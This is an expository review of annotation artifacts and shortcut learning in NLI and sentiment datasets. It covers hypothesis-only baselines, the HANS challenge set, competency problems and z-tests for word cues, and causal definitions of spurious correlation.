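# Subtle and unknown dataset biases in larger pretrained language models

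## Dataset biases and the question about larger models

A dataset bias, or artifact, is a correlation between a property of an input and its label that comes from how people made the dataset and may not hold elsewhere. For example, if the writers of a set of sentences tended to put "not" into the false ones, then "not" predicts falsehood in that set, and a language model can score well on it by looking for the word. A cue is any property of the input, from a single word to a style of writing, that a model could use to predict the label. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a dataset bias instead of performing the intended task.

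Around 2018, researchers found several strong cues in the standard datasets for language understanding. Larger models have since done better on the tests for those cues. These models may have learned the task, or they may now rely on weaker or stranger cues that nobody has written a test for.

During pretraining, these models learn from a large body of unlabelled text, often by predicting hidden words. During fine-tuning, developers train them further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task, and each update moves the model's outputs closer to the labels. The model can learn any cue that helps it match the labels, even one unrelated to the task. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) trace such shortcuts to the labelled data, the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure. Most of the early evidence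 concerns the labelled data.

### How crowdworkers wrote the data

Much of that evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It neither entails nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", so the label is neutral. The label depends on both sentences. If the premise said that two dogs were sitting on a sofa, the couch sentence would be true.

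*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) used this example in its instructions to the crowdworkers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 workers saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the method with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. The resulting corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs from 387 writers.

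Someone who has to write hundreds of such sentences quickly will develop habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an example based on a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis replaces the detail with a count of at least three people. The neutral one adds a purpose, providing for her family. The contradiction uses "not" to deny that she is taking money for the sticks. The same habits recur across the corpus. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, purposes and reasons with neutral, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" with contradiction. Some of this may come from the instructions, whose example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. "Cat" predicts contradiction, probably because so many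 of the photos show dogs.

These biases are in the collection as a whole, which is why checking examples one by one does not reveal them. They don't make any single example wrong. When Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of SNLI relabelled, at least three of five annotators agreed on 98% of the pairs.

### The negation cue and the hypothesis-only baseline

Gururangan and colleagues measured the skew by training fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to perform, so if the hypotheses didn't give away the label, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common one. On SNLI it reached 67.0% accuracy, against 34.3% for guessing. On MNLI it reached 53.9% for the genres that also appear in the training set, against 35.4%.

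Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural model. The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. They also looked for words that give away the label, by dividing the number of times a word occurs with a label by its total occurrences. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, since sleep rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Nobody" scored 1.00, but occurred only 52 times. In a larger sample of SNLI, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found a score of 0.93 for "nobody" over 592 occurrences.

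Replacing the crowdworkers with language models has not removed the problem, and text written to instructions seems to contain cues whoever writes it. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on what the models wrote. These classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for the same method on the human-written SNLI. The training set GPT-4 wrote contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human ones, so the two sets of cues overlap.

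Finding a cue in a dataset does not prove that models use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of three ordinary NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons.

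Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested reliance more directly. They took examples that a model relying on cues could solve, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a lush green field, but follows from one set in the Sahara. RoBERTa, a pretrained model with BERT's design and about ten times as much pretraining text, gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. A model given only words and short phrases did so in 16%. RoBERTa therefore used the premise most of the time, despite the cues in its training data. For the sixth change, from neutral to entailment, it was right only 42% of the time.

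### Word overlap and HANS

The third well-known cue is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Workers often made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can therefore do well by predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise.

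The overlap rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". It also predicts entailment when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training set that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could keep the overlap rule and handle those exceptions with a second shortcut.

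McCoy and colleagues built HANS to detect when a model uses the rule. HANS is a challenge set, a set of test examples designed so that a specific shortcut gives the wrong answer. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis always reuses words from the premise, but the premise entails it in only half of the pairs. Some templates reuse words in any order, some reuse a continuous run of words, and some reuse a complete grammatical unit, as in the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The artist slept".

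The four models tested on HANS, including BERT, then the state of the art, had been fine-tuned on MNLI. All four were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, they mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that simply swap subject and object. Human volunteers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they made errors about equally often on entailment and non-entailment pairs, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' pattern of errors.

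A good score on HANS is harder to interpret. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the types in HANS to the training data, most models did very well on it. When they held some types out of training, BERT handled several of them but scored 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis. The training data still contained many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. The researchers could see this only because they had held back the right examples.

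### What "subtle" and "unknown" mean

Researchers use "subtle" for two different properties. A cue can be subtle because its statistical link to the label is weak. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a task that requires understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, and they tested every word in SNLI against that standard. Many common words failed, including "for" and "to", which lean slightly towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment. Each is a poor predictor, yet together they affect models. When the researchers fed single words to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, it gave entailment 14.7% more probability on average for words with a strong statistical link to that label than for words with a weak one. (A one-word input is an odd one, so the size of the effect on full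 sentences could differ.)

A cue can also be subtle because people have trouble seeing or naming it, even when it predicts the label well. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one more word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples it had failed. In one of these, the extra word was "camera", the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the model now correctly answered contradiction. A human reader would see no contradiction between a camera and a crying boy, but in the training data children near cameras tend to be smiling.

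Feng and colleagues also constructed an extreme case, in which one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together reveal the label. Neither word alone helps predict the label, so premise-only and hypothesis-only tests would both find no bias, although a model given both the premise and the hypothesis can solve the dataset perfectly.

A bias can be subtle in one sense but not the other. The link between "to" and neutral is weak but easy to describe, while features of writing style can be strong but hard to describe.

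In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) call a bias unknown when the information about its cues is too imprecise for existing correction methods to pick out the examples that may contain it. Suspecting that annotators have habits is therefore not enough to make those habits known. An unknown bias can become known, as word overlap did once researchers had described it. Utama and colleagues point out that such descriptions have depended on researchers' intuition about each task, so the list of known biases partly reflects where people thought to look.

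### Three hypotheses about larger models

Larger models with more pretraining do better on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) measured 62.5% for the smaller BERT and 77.1% for the larger RoBERTa. At least three hypotheses fit this kind of result.

The first possibility is that larger models rely less on all cues because they have learned more of the task. Tu and colleagues' results partly support this. They found that pretrained models improve by generalising from the few training examples that break the overlap rule, and that most fall to near chance once enough of those examples are removed. This mechanism could also work for cues nobody has identified, but only where the training data contain exceptions to them.

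The second is substitution, where larger models rely less on known cues because they rely more on unknown ones. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes something close to this, an arms race in which dataset builders filter out easy examples and stronger models find correlations that are harder to detect in what remains. One of its examples is SWAG, a commonsense reasoning test whose builders filtered it against earlier models. The first baselines scored 59% on it, and BERT soon reached 86%. Substitution could explain that rise, but so could BERT being better at the task.

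The third hypothesis is that larger models use more cues and give each one less weight. Gardner and colleagues found that common words had slight effects, which makes this plausible, but they did not compare model sizes.

An invented example shows what would separate the three. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for the correct label, and answers correctly when the total is above zero. The small model gets 1 point from real understanding of the task and 3 from word overlap. The large model also has 4 points in all, divided as each hypothesis would have it:

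- If it relies less on all cues, it gets 3.5 from understanding and 0.5 from overlap.
- Under substitution, it gets 1 from understanding, 0.5 from overlap and 2.5 from one unknown cue.
- If it uses more cues with less weight, it gets 1 from understanding and 0.3 from each of ten cues, of which overlap is one.

A cue that points to the wrong label subtracts its points instead of adding them.

| Test | Small model | Large: less reliance on all cues | Large: substitution | Large: more cues, less weight each |
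|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set, all cues point the right way | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Overlap points the wrong way, other cues absent (as in HANS) | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| One unknown cue points the wrong way | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3.4 |
| All cues point the wrong way | −2 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

All three versions of the large model pass the test for word overlap, and the small model fails it. A challenge set for a named cue therefore cannot distinguish the hypotheses, however large the improvement. Adding more challenge sets of the same kind does not fix this. Shortcut Suite, from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), tests large language models on several types of shortcut, mainly on NLI, but each test is still for a shortcut that someone had already thought of.

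The last two rows do separate the hypotheses. If the substitution hypothesis is right, reversing one particular unknown cue makes the large model fail. If the model spreads its weight over many cues, reversing any one of them has little effect, and performance drops only when many change together. If it relies less on all cues, it performs well on both tests.

Researchers cannot deliberately reverse a cue they cannot identify. They can plant a cue in the training data and reverse it later, which gives them full control, but the planted cue may not resemble natural ones. They can also test the model on examples from people who wrote none of the training data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists this among the usual ways to check whether a model uses a cue, since new writers will not share the old writers' habits. This test does not require identifying the cue, but it changes many things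 at once, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show whether the model relied on one strong unknown cue or many weak ones.

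## Why any word in a finite dataset can predict the label

Gardner and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that a dataset contains many cues, not just a few such as negation words and word overlap. They reason that people inevitably collect examples with some bias, and that in a large dataset even a slight bias gives common words a measurable link to the label. If so, a larger model that stopped relying on negation words and word overlap could still use other words as cues.

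### Competency problems

The argument starts from the claim that a sentence's meaning comes from how its words combine, and that each word alone reveals little about the meaning of the whole. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be used sarcastically, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that one word.

Gardner and colleagues turn this claim into a condition on data. Let x_i be the presence of word i and y the label. The condition is that p(y | x_i), the probability of the label given the word, is the same for every label, so it is 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 in SNLI, which has three. A task that meets this condition for every word is a competency problem. It can still be solvable, because combinations of words can determine the label even when no single word predicts it.

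Ordinary text does not meet the condition. The word "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants to sort reviews should use it. But they argue that a model can learn this correlation without learning how language expresses an opinion. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) disputes that all such correlations have the same status and uses causal reasoning to distinguish among them. The statistics apply under either view because they measure how far a dataset departs from uniformity, not whether the departure does harm.

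### Biased selection

People who write or collect examples favour some combinations of words and labels over others. Gardner and colleagues model this as rejection sampling, which means drawing examples at random and discarding some of them. Suppose someone draws film reviews from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", they discard it with probability r and draw again. They keep all other reviews.

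Suppose the person draws 200 reviews containing "amazing", half of them positive, and r is 0.1. They keep all 100 positive reviews and about 90 of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" is now 100/190, or 0.526. In general, the positive reviews keep their original share of 1/2 and the negative ones shrink to (1 − r)/2, so

p(y | x_i) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

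The replacement draws go through the same process, so they don't change this ratio. The ratio is 0.5 when r = 0, as the competency condition requires, and 0.667 when r = 0.5. When r = 1, the word never appears with the negative label, and "nobody" in SNLI is close to that extreme.

In a finite dataset, the observed share varies around 1/(2 − r). Each of the n examples containing the word is positive with that probability, so the variance of the observed share is (1 − r)/(2 − r)² divided by n. The formula in Gardner and colleagues' paper squares this fraction before dividing by n, which appears to be a mistake. With r = 0, it would give a single toss of a fair coin a variance of 1/16, when the correct value is 1/4. This does not affect their conclusions, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under either formula.

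More data from the same process therefore does not remove the bias. As n grows, the observed share converges to 0.526 instead of 0.5. A test set collected the same way will have the same skew, so a model that uses the word will score better on that test set.

Adding annotators removes only some of the bias. If some people avoid "amazing" in negative reviews and others avoid it in positive ones, their habits cancel out. But annotators who read the same instructions or share the same stereotypes will tend to be biased in the same direction, and that bias remains however many people take part.

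The model is a simplification. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the outcome of writing sentences is similar to that of mentally drawing and discarding them, not that anyone writes this way. The model also treats each word separately, but someone who discards a review for containing "amazing" discards all its other words too.

### A test for every word

To find out which words depart from uniformity, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. Let p̂ be the observed share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, p₀ the share expected without bias, and n the number of occurrences. The test statistic is

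z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The statistic z measures the departure from p₀ in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and testing each of them at the usual 1% level would flag about 280 by chance even if the dataset had no bias at all. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The result, 0.01/28,000, corresponds to a z of about 4.96. With p₀ = 1/3, the share a word must reach depends heavily on how often it occurs:

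| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed to flag it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 34.1% |

A word that occurs 100 times must be obviously skewed towards one label to count as predicting it. A skew of little more than two percentage points is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times, and no one would notice a skew that small by reading examples. This is how words like "for" and "to" end up on the list of predictive words.

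The same calculation explains why larger datasets appear more biased. In a dataset with two labels, a word with r = 0.1 has an expected z of about 0.5 after 100 occurrences, which is indistinguishable from chance, and about 5.3 after 10,000. The selection bias is the same, but 10,000 occurrences are enough to detect it. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where a sample of about a quarter of the data had far fewer flagged words than the full set. A short list of flagged words can therefore mean that a dataset has little bias or that it is small.

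Earlier work mostly ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a label occurs with a word to how often it occurs overall. In a dataset with balanced labels, this amounts to ranking words by p̂ and ignoring n. Words that occur only once then rank highest, so researchers had to set an arbitrary minimum frequency. The z-test accounts for both skew and frequency, but a higher z does not necessarily mean a stronger cue. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) reports a z of 93 for "sleeping" and 68 for "nobody", both for contradiction. "Nobody" is the more reliable predictor, but its z is lower because it is rarer.

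Other researchers have used the test to check their own datasets. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test set for judging whether statements of common sense are plausible, has 83 flagged words in a vocabulary of 3,852, excluding words that occur fewer than 20 times. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) ran the test while building *JAMP*, a Japanese NLI dataset about time expressions. They generated its sentences from templates, so they could change the vocabulary and templates whenever a word became too predictive. The final dataset had one flagged word, close to the threshold, whereas an earlier English dataset on the same subject had many. This suggests that builders can largely control single-word cues when a program writes the sentences. However, about 40% of the sentences generated for the test set were unnatural or otherwise unusable, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

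A flagged word is not necessarily an artifact. Gardner and colleagues also tested verb-preposition pairs in a set of parsed sentences, where the task is to decide what a phrase modifies. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. Many pairs had a significant skew, but for "have" and "of" the skew reflects English grammar, since "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or unusual constructions.

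### Chance correlations

A word can predict the label in a finite dataset by chance, even if the data was selected without bias. Suppose a word occurs five times in data with two equally common labels and has no real link to either. The probability that all five occurrences have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 will look like perfect predictors.

If the annotators write more examples, a chance correlation will usually disappear, but one due to their habits will remain. Relying on chance correlations therefore lowers a model's score on an ordinary test set, while relying on the annotators' habits raises it. The biased selection that comes from these habits is thus the more serious problem for anyone who judges models by their test scores.

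The corrected z-test mostly excludes chance correlations, but only by ignoring rare words. In SNLI, a word that always has the same label must occur about 14 times to be significant at the corrected level. Many more words qualify under less strict criteria. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) classed 15,864 of the 58,230 words in a Chinese question-matching training set as biased, meaning highly correlated with one label, and these words occur in almost half of the examples. Most words in a vocabulary of that size are rare, so chance probably accounts for part of the total.

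The z-test also assumes that occurrences of a word are independent, which they often are not. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), which used a related test to compare the words in journal articles that models scored high and low, notes that several articles by one author or team on the same topic violate this assumption. SNLI has a similar problem because its roughly 2,500 workers wrote about 230 pairs each on average. If a word occurs 100 times, one person may have written many of those occurrences. They then provide less evidence about annotators in general than 100 independent choices would, and the test overstates the statistical significance.

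Training does not test whether a correlation is statistically significant. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) notes that N tosses of a fair coin typically produce an imbalance on the order of √N, and that an ordinary classifier will try to use such imbalances by giving them some weight. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers added a small pattern to a few images with the same label in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, and the networks learned to associate the pattern with that label. This shows that a network can learn a correlation from a few examples, but not how often this happens in text, where a rare word surrounded by other words may be harder to learn than a planted pattern that is the same every time.

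### Whether models use the flagged words

Besides the one-word test of ALBERT, Gardner and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on RTE, a much smaller entailment dataset. They assigned each word that occurs at least 20 times to the label for which it had the highest z. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. They entered each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability the model assigned to the label.

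On SNLI, the gap between the two groups was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the gap for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to RTE having about a hundredth as much data as SNLI, which fits the argument that weak cues become usable as a dataset grows. But the experiments used different models for the two datasets, so size may not be the only reason.

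The main weakness is still the one-word input, which Gardner and colleagues chose because swapping words within real sentences would have made most of them nonsensical. The high-scoring groups also probably mixed weak cues with strong ones. The contradiction group, for instance, likely included "sleeping", "nobody" and "no", which are among the highest-scoring features for that label in SNLI. The averages therefore do not show how much a word like "to" matters.

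An alternative is to remove the flagged features from the training data and see what changes. Wu and colleagues extended the z-test to pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the label predicted by a BERT model that saw only the hypothesis. They then rebuilt the dataset in batches. Before adding each batch, they found the most skewed features in the data accepted so far and rejected any new example that contained one.

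This reduced SNLI from 549,000 examples to 127,000. To make up for the loss, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write new examples and filtered those in the same way. They then compared BERT models trained on the original SNLI and on a filtered set of the same size. Training on the filtered set raised accuracy on the hard part of the SNLI test set from 80.3% to 82.4%, and lowered accuracy on the full test set from 90.5% to 87.6%. This is what one would expect if the model trained on the original set had been using the filtered cues, since they help on the full test set but not on the hard part. For MNLI, the best of three filtered versions raised accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%, although scores varied considerably between training runs.

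These results are better evidence of reliance than those from one-word inputs, because the models read full sentences. But Wu and colleagues filtered many kinds of features together, including overlap, so we cannot attribute the gains to single words. The filtering was also incomplete. The most skewed features in their version of SNLI still had z-scores of 15 to 17, far above the 4.96 needed to flag a single word in the original.

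### Local edits

Dataset builders can also try to weaken a cue by editing examples instead of discarding them. An annotator makes a small change to an example and labels the result. Whether this removes the bias depends on how often the edits change the label, a rate that Gardner and colleagues call edit sensitivity.

Suppose that two thirds of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and that annotators edit other parts of these reviews while leaving the word in place. If no edit changes the label, the edited reviews are still two thirds positive. If every edit changes it, they are one third positive, and the word predicts the label as well as before, only in the opposite direction. If half of the edits change it, regardless of the original label, the edited reviews are half positive and the word carries no information. Gardner and colleagues prove a general version of this result,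 assuming that which words an annotator changes and whether the label changes are independent. (The version in the conference proceedings contained an error, which they later corrected.)

They compared the result with existing edited data from two tasks. In BoolQ, where the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph, edits changed the answer about 43% of the time for a typical word in the questions. Many words in the original questions favoured "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a significant skew. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

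Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that change the label about half the time, but this advice applies to the edited examples alone. In the invented example, if the edited reviews are pooled with the originals, edits that always change the label would exactly cancel the original bias, because two thirds and one third average to a half. Edits that change it half the time would leave 58% of the pooled reviews positive. The cancellation only works for words that the annotators leave alone. To turn a positive review into a negative one, they have to replace words like "amazing", and the replacements will correlate with the new label as the original words did with the old one.

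Human edits do not meet the independence assumption either, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators choose which words to change to get a particular label, so local editing can introduce new cues while it removes old ones. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset builders to keep running the z-test on the edited data.

### How weak cues add up

A word that shifts the probability of a label by two percentage points is a weak predictor on its own, but a model can combine many such words, and together they can predict the label strongly.

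A task with two equally common labels might have 101 cues that each point to the correct label 55% of the time, with independent errors. A model that follows only one cue is right 55% of the time. A model that follows the majority is right about 84% of the time, because more than half of the cues are unlikely to be wrong at once. With 1,001 such cues, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

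Suppose a researcher removes two of the 101 cues from the data. The majority vote of the remaining 99 is still right about 84% of the time, roughly a quarter of a percentage point less than before. A test built around either cue would show almost no reliance on it, yet all of the model's accuracy above 50% would come from cues. This is a pure case of the third hypothesis about larger models, with many cues and little weight on each.

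Tsipras and colleagues analyse a similar case mathematically. Their hypothetical task has one fairly strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many very weak ones. With 10,000 weak features, each might match the label only 51% of the time, yet their average can be right more than 99% of the time. A standard linear classifier trained on this task relies mainly on the weak features because together they predict the label better than the strong one. If someone shifts all the weak features slightly towards the wrong label, the classifier's accuracy falls below 1%, although the strong feature is unchanged and would still give 95% accuracy by itself.

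This task was designed to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and its features are numbers instead of words. Nobody can shift every word in a sentence by a small amount, but a change of annotators could alter many weak cues at once.

In SNLI, the words of a hypothesis do appear to be much more informative together than individually. The highest z that Wu and colleagues report for a single word is 102, for "outside" with the entailment label. The prediction of their hypothesis-only BERT model, treated as a feature, had a z between 422 and 436, depending on the label. That model can use all the words in the hypothesis and their order. Simple word cues seem to explain much of what such models do. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a simple classifier that used only single words and negation predicted with more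 than 78% accuracy which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model confident.

The calculation with 101 cues assumes that the cues are independent, but real cues rarely are. "Outside" and "outdoors" come from the same habit of replacing a specific place with a general one, so they tend to be right or wrong for the same reasons. If all 101 cues were perfect copies of one another, the majority would be right only 55% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair would make the 101 cues predict only about as well as nine independent ones, and the majority would be right about 62% of the time.

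Dependence therefore makes a large collection of weak cues less useful to a model than their simple sum suggests, and harder to study. When cues overlap, removing one changes even less, because the others still carry most of its information. When cues share a source, such as the instructions or one worker's style, changing that source can make many of them mislead the model at once. The result would look like the failure of one strong unknown cue, and in a sense it would be, since the shared source itself predicts the label.

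### From single words to combinations

Removing every single-word correlation would still leave correlations with combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky demonstrate this with a small sentiment dataset:

| Split | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
| Training | not bad | positive |
| Test | not very good | negative |
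| Test | good | positive |

In the training examples, each of the four words appears once with each label, so the data meet the competency condition exactly. A model can get a perfect training score either by learning what "not" does, which lets it solve everything, or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorises the pairs will label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and will have to guess on "good", because it has never seen the word outside a pair.

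The argument that single-word correlations are spurious also applies to pairs of words. "Very good" is usually positive, but the right context can reverse it, just as it can reverse "amazing". The same is true of longer phrases, so Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that removing every spurious correlation requires balancing combinations of words too.

Even finding the skewed pairs is difficult. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs, and correcting for that many tests raises the required z from 4.96 to about 6.6. A pair also cannot occur in more examples than the rarer of its two words, so most pairs would be too rare to test. Wu and colleagues made the task manageable by considering only adjacent words, and found high scores for pairs such as "for a" (neutral) and "is sleeping" (contradiction). Such a search would not find a cue that depends on two distant words,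 or on one word in each sentence.

Balancing combinations of features can also remove the information a model needs to learn a task, as Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate with XOR. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither input predicts the output by itself, which makes XOR a competency problem, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs as well, Schwartz and Stanovsky add four examples that put an extra symbol before each pair and reverse its output. For example, 0 and 1 give 1 without the symbol and 0 with it. The pair then no longer predicts the output, so a model can't learn XOR from it.

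In this example, a model could still recover the output from all three symbols, because the extra one marks the reversed cases. But the builder could go on to balance larger groups. Once the builder has balanced every combination up to the length of the longest example, even complete examples do not predict their labels, so there is nothing left to learn. Balancing too little, however, leaves shortcuts in the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level in between removes all the spurious correlations while keeping what a model needs to learn, and whether a balancing method could find it.

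## Telling harmful cues from legitimate ones

Almost every word predicts the label to some degree, and balancing away every correlation would leave nothing to learn, so dataset builders have to choose which cues to remove. Gardner and colleagues treat all correlations between single words and labels as spurious, which does not help builders choose. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Jacob Eisenstein objects with the example "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict positive reviews in some dataset. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

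This replacement test corresponds precisely to counterfactual invariance in causal reasoning. A label is counterfactually invariant to a cue if changing only the cue would never change the label. If such a cue still predicts the label, the correlation must have another source, such as the tastes of the people who wrote the reviews, and it may disappear when other people write them.

### The pizza and sushi grammar

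Eisenstein compares this causal criterion with the competency condition in a small artificial grammar. Every sentence has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb that is plain or negated ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective that is favourable or unfavourable. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. Three parameters control how often the combinations occur:

- α links the food to the sentiment. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4. Negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability (1 − α)/4.
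- β₊ is the share of positive reviews that use a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("was delicious"). The others negate an unfavourable one ("wasn't disappointing").
- β₋ is the share of negative reviews that use a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing"). The others negate a favourable one ("wasn't delicious").

The share of pizza reviews that are positive is therefore (1 + α)/2. The table gives the share of positive reviews among those that contain each cue, for invented values. A cue is uninformative when that share is 50%.

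| Parameters | "Pizza" | Negated verb | Favourable adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4, β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.7 | 70% | 25% | 75% |
| α = 0, β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.7 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| α = 0, β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| α = 0, β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| α = 0, β₊ = 0.5, β₋ = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Does changing the cue change the sentiment? | Never | Always | Always |

With α = 0.4, "pizza" predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" never changes the sentiment. When β₊ = β₋, positive and negative reviews contain negation equally often, so "wasn't" doesn't predict the sentiment by itself, even though adding or removing it always reverses the sentiment. The adjective becomes uninformative when β₊ = 1 − β₋, for example if reviewers are too polite to write "disappointing" and nearly always write "wasn't delicious" instead.

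All three cues are uninformative only when α is 0 and both β parameters are exactly one half. This would require half of all positive reviews to say something like "wasn't disappointing". A larger grammar would add more conditions of this kind, so Eisenstein concludes that real text will almost never meet the competency condition, even if no annotator is biased.

Eisenstein also argues that correlations like the one with pizza are the more dangerous kind, because the frequencies of words and topics change more easily between domains than the meanings of words do. If a model relies on "pizza" and the next group of reviewers prefers sushi, α becomes negative and the model does worse than guessing. The argument is weaker for "delicious", because its meaning is stable but the rate of negation is also a frequency. If β₋ fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the accuracy of a model that used only the adjective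 would fall from 90% to 50%. Gardner and colleagues had this kind of concern about "amazing", and the causal criterion does not remove it.

Applying the causal criterion requires knowing what the label depends on. Nobody can write a complete causal model of English, but people often know part of it, for instance that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors are in the film. According to Eisenstein, no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without such domain knowledge.

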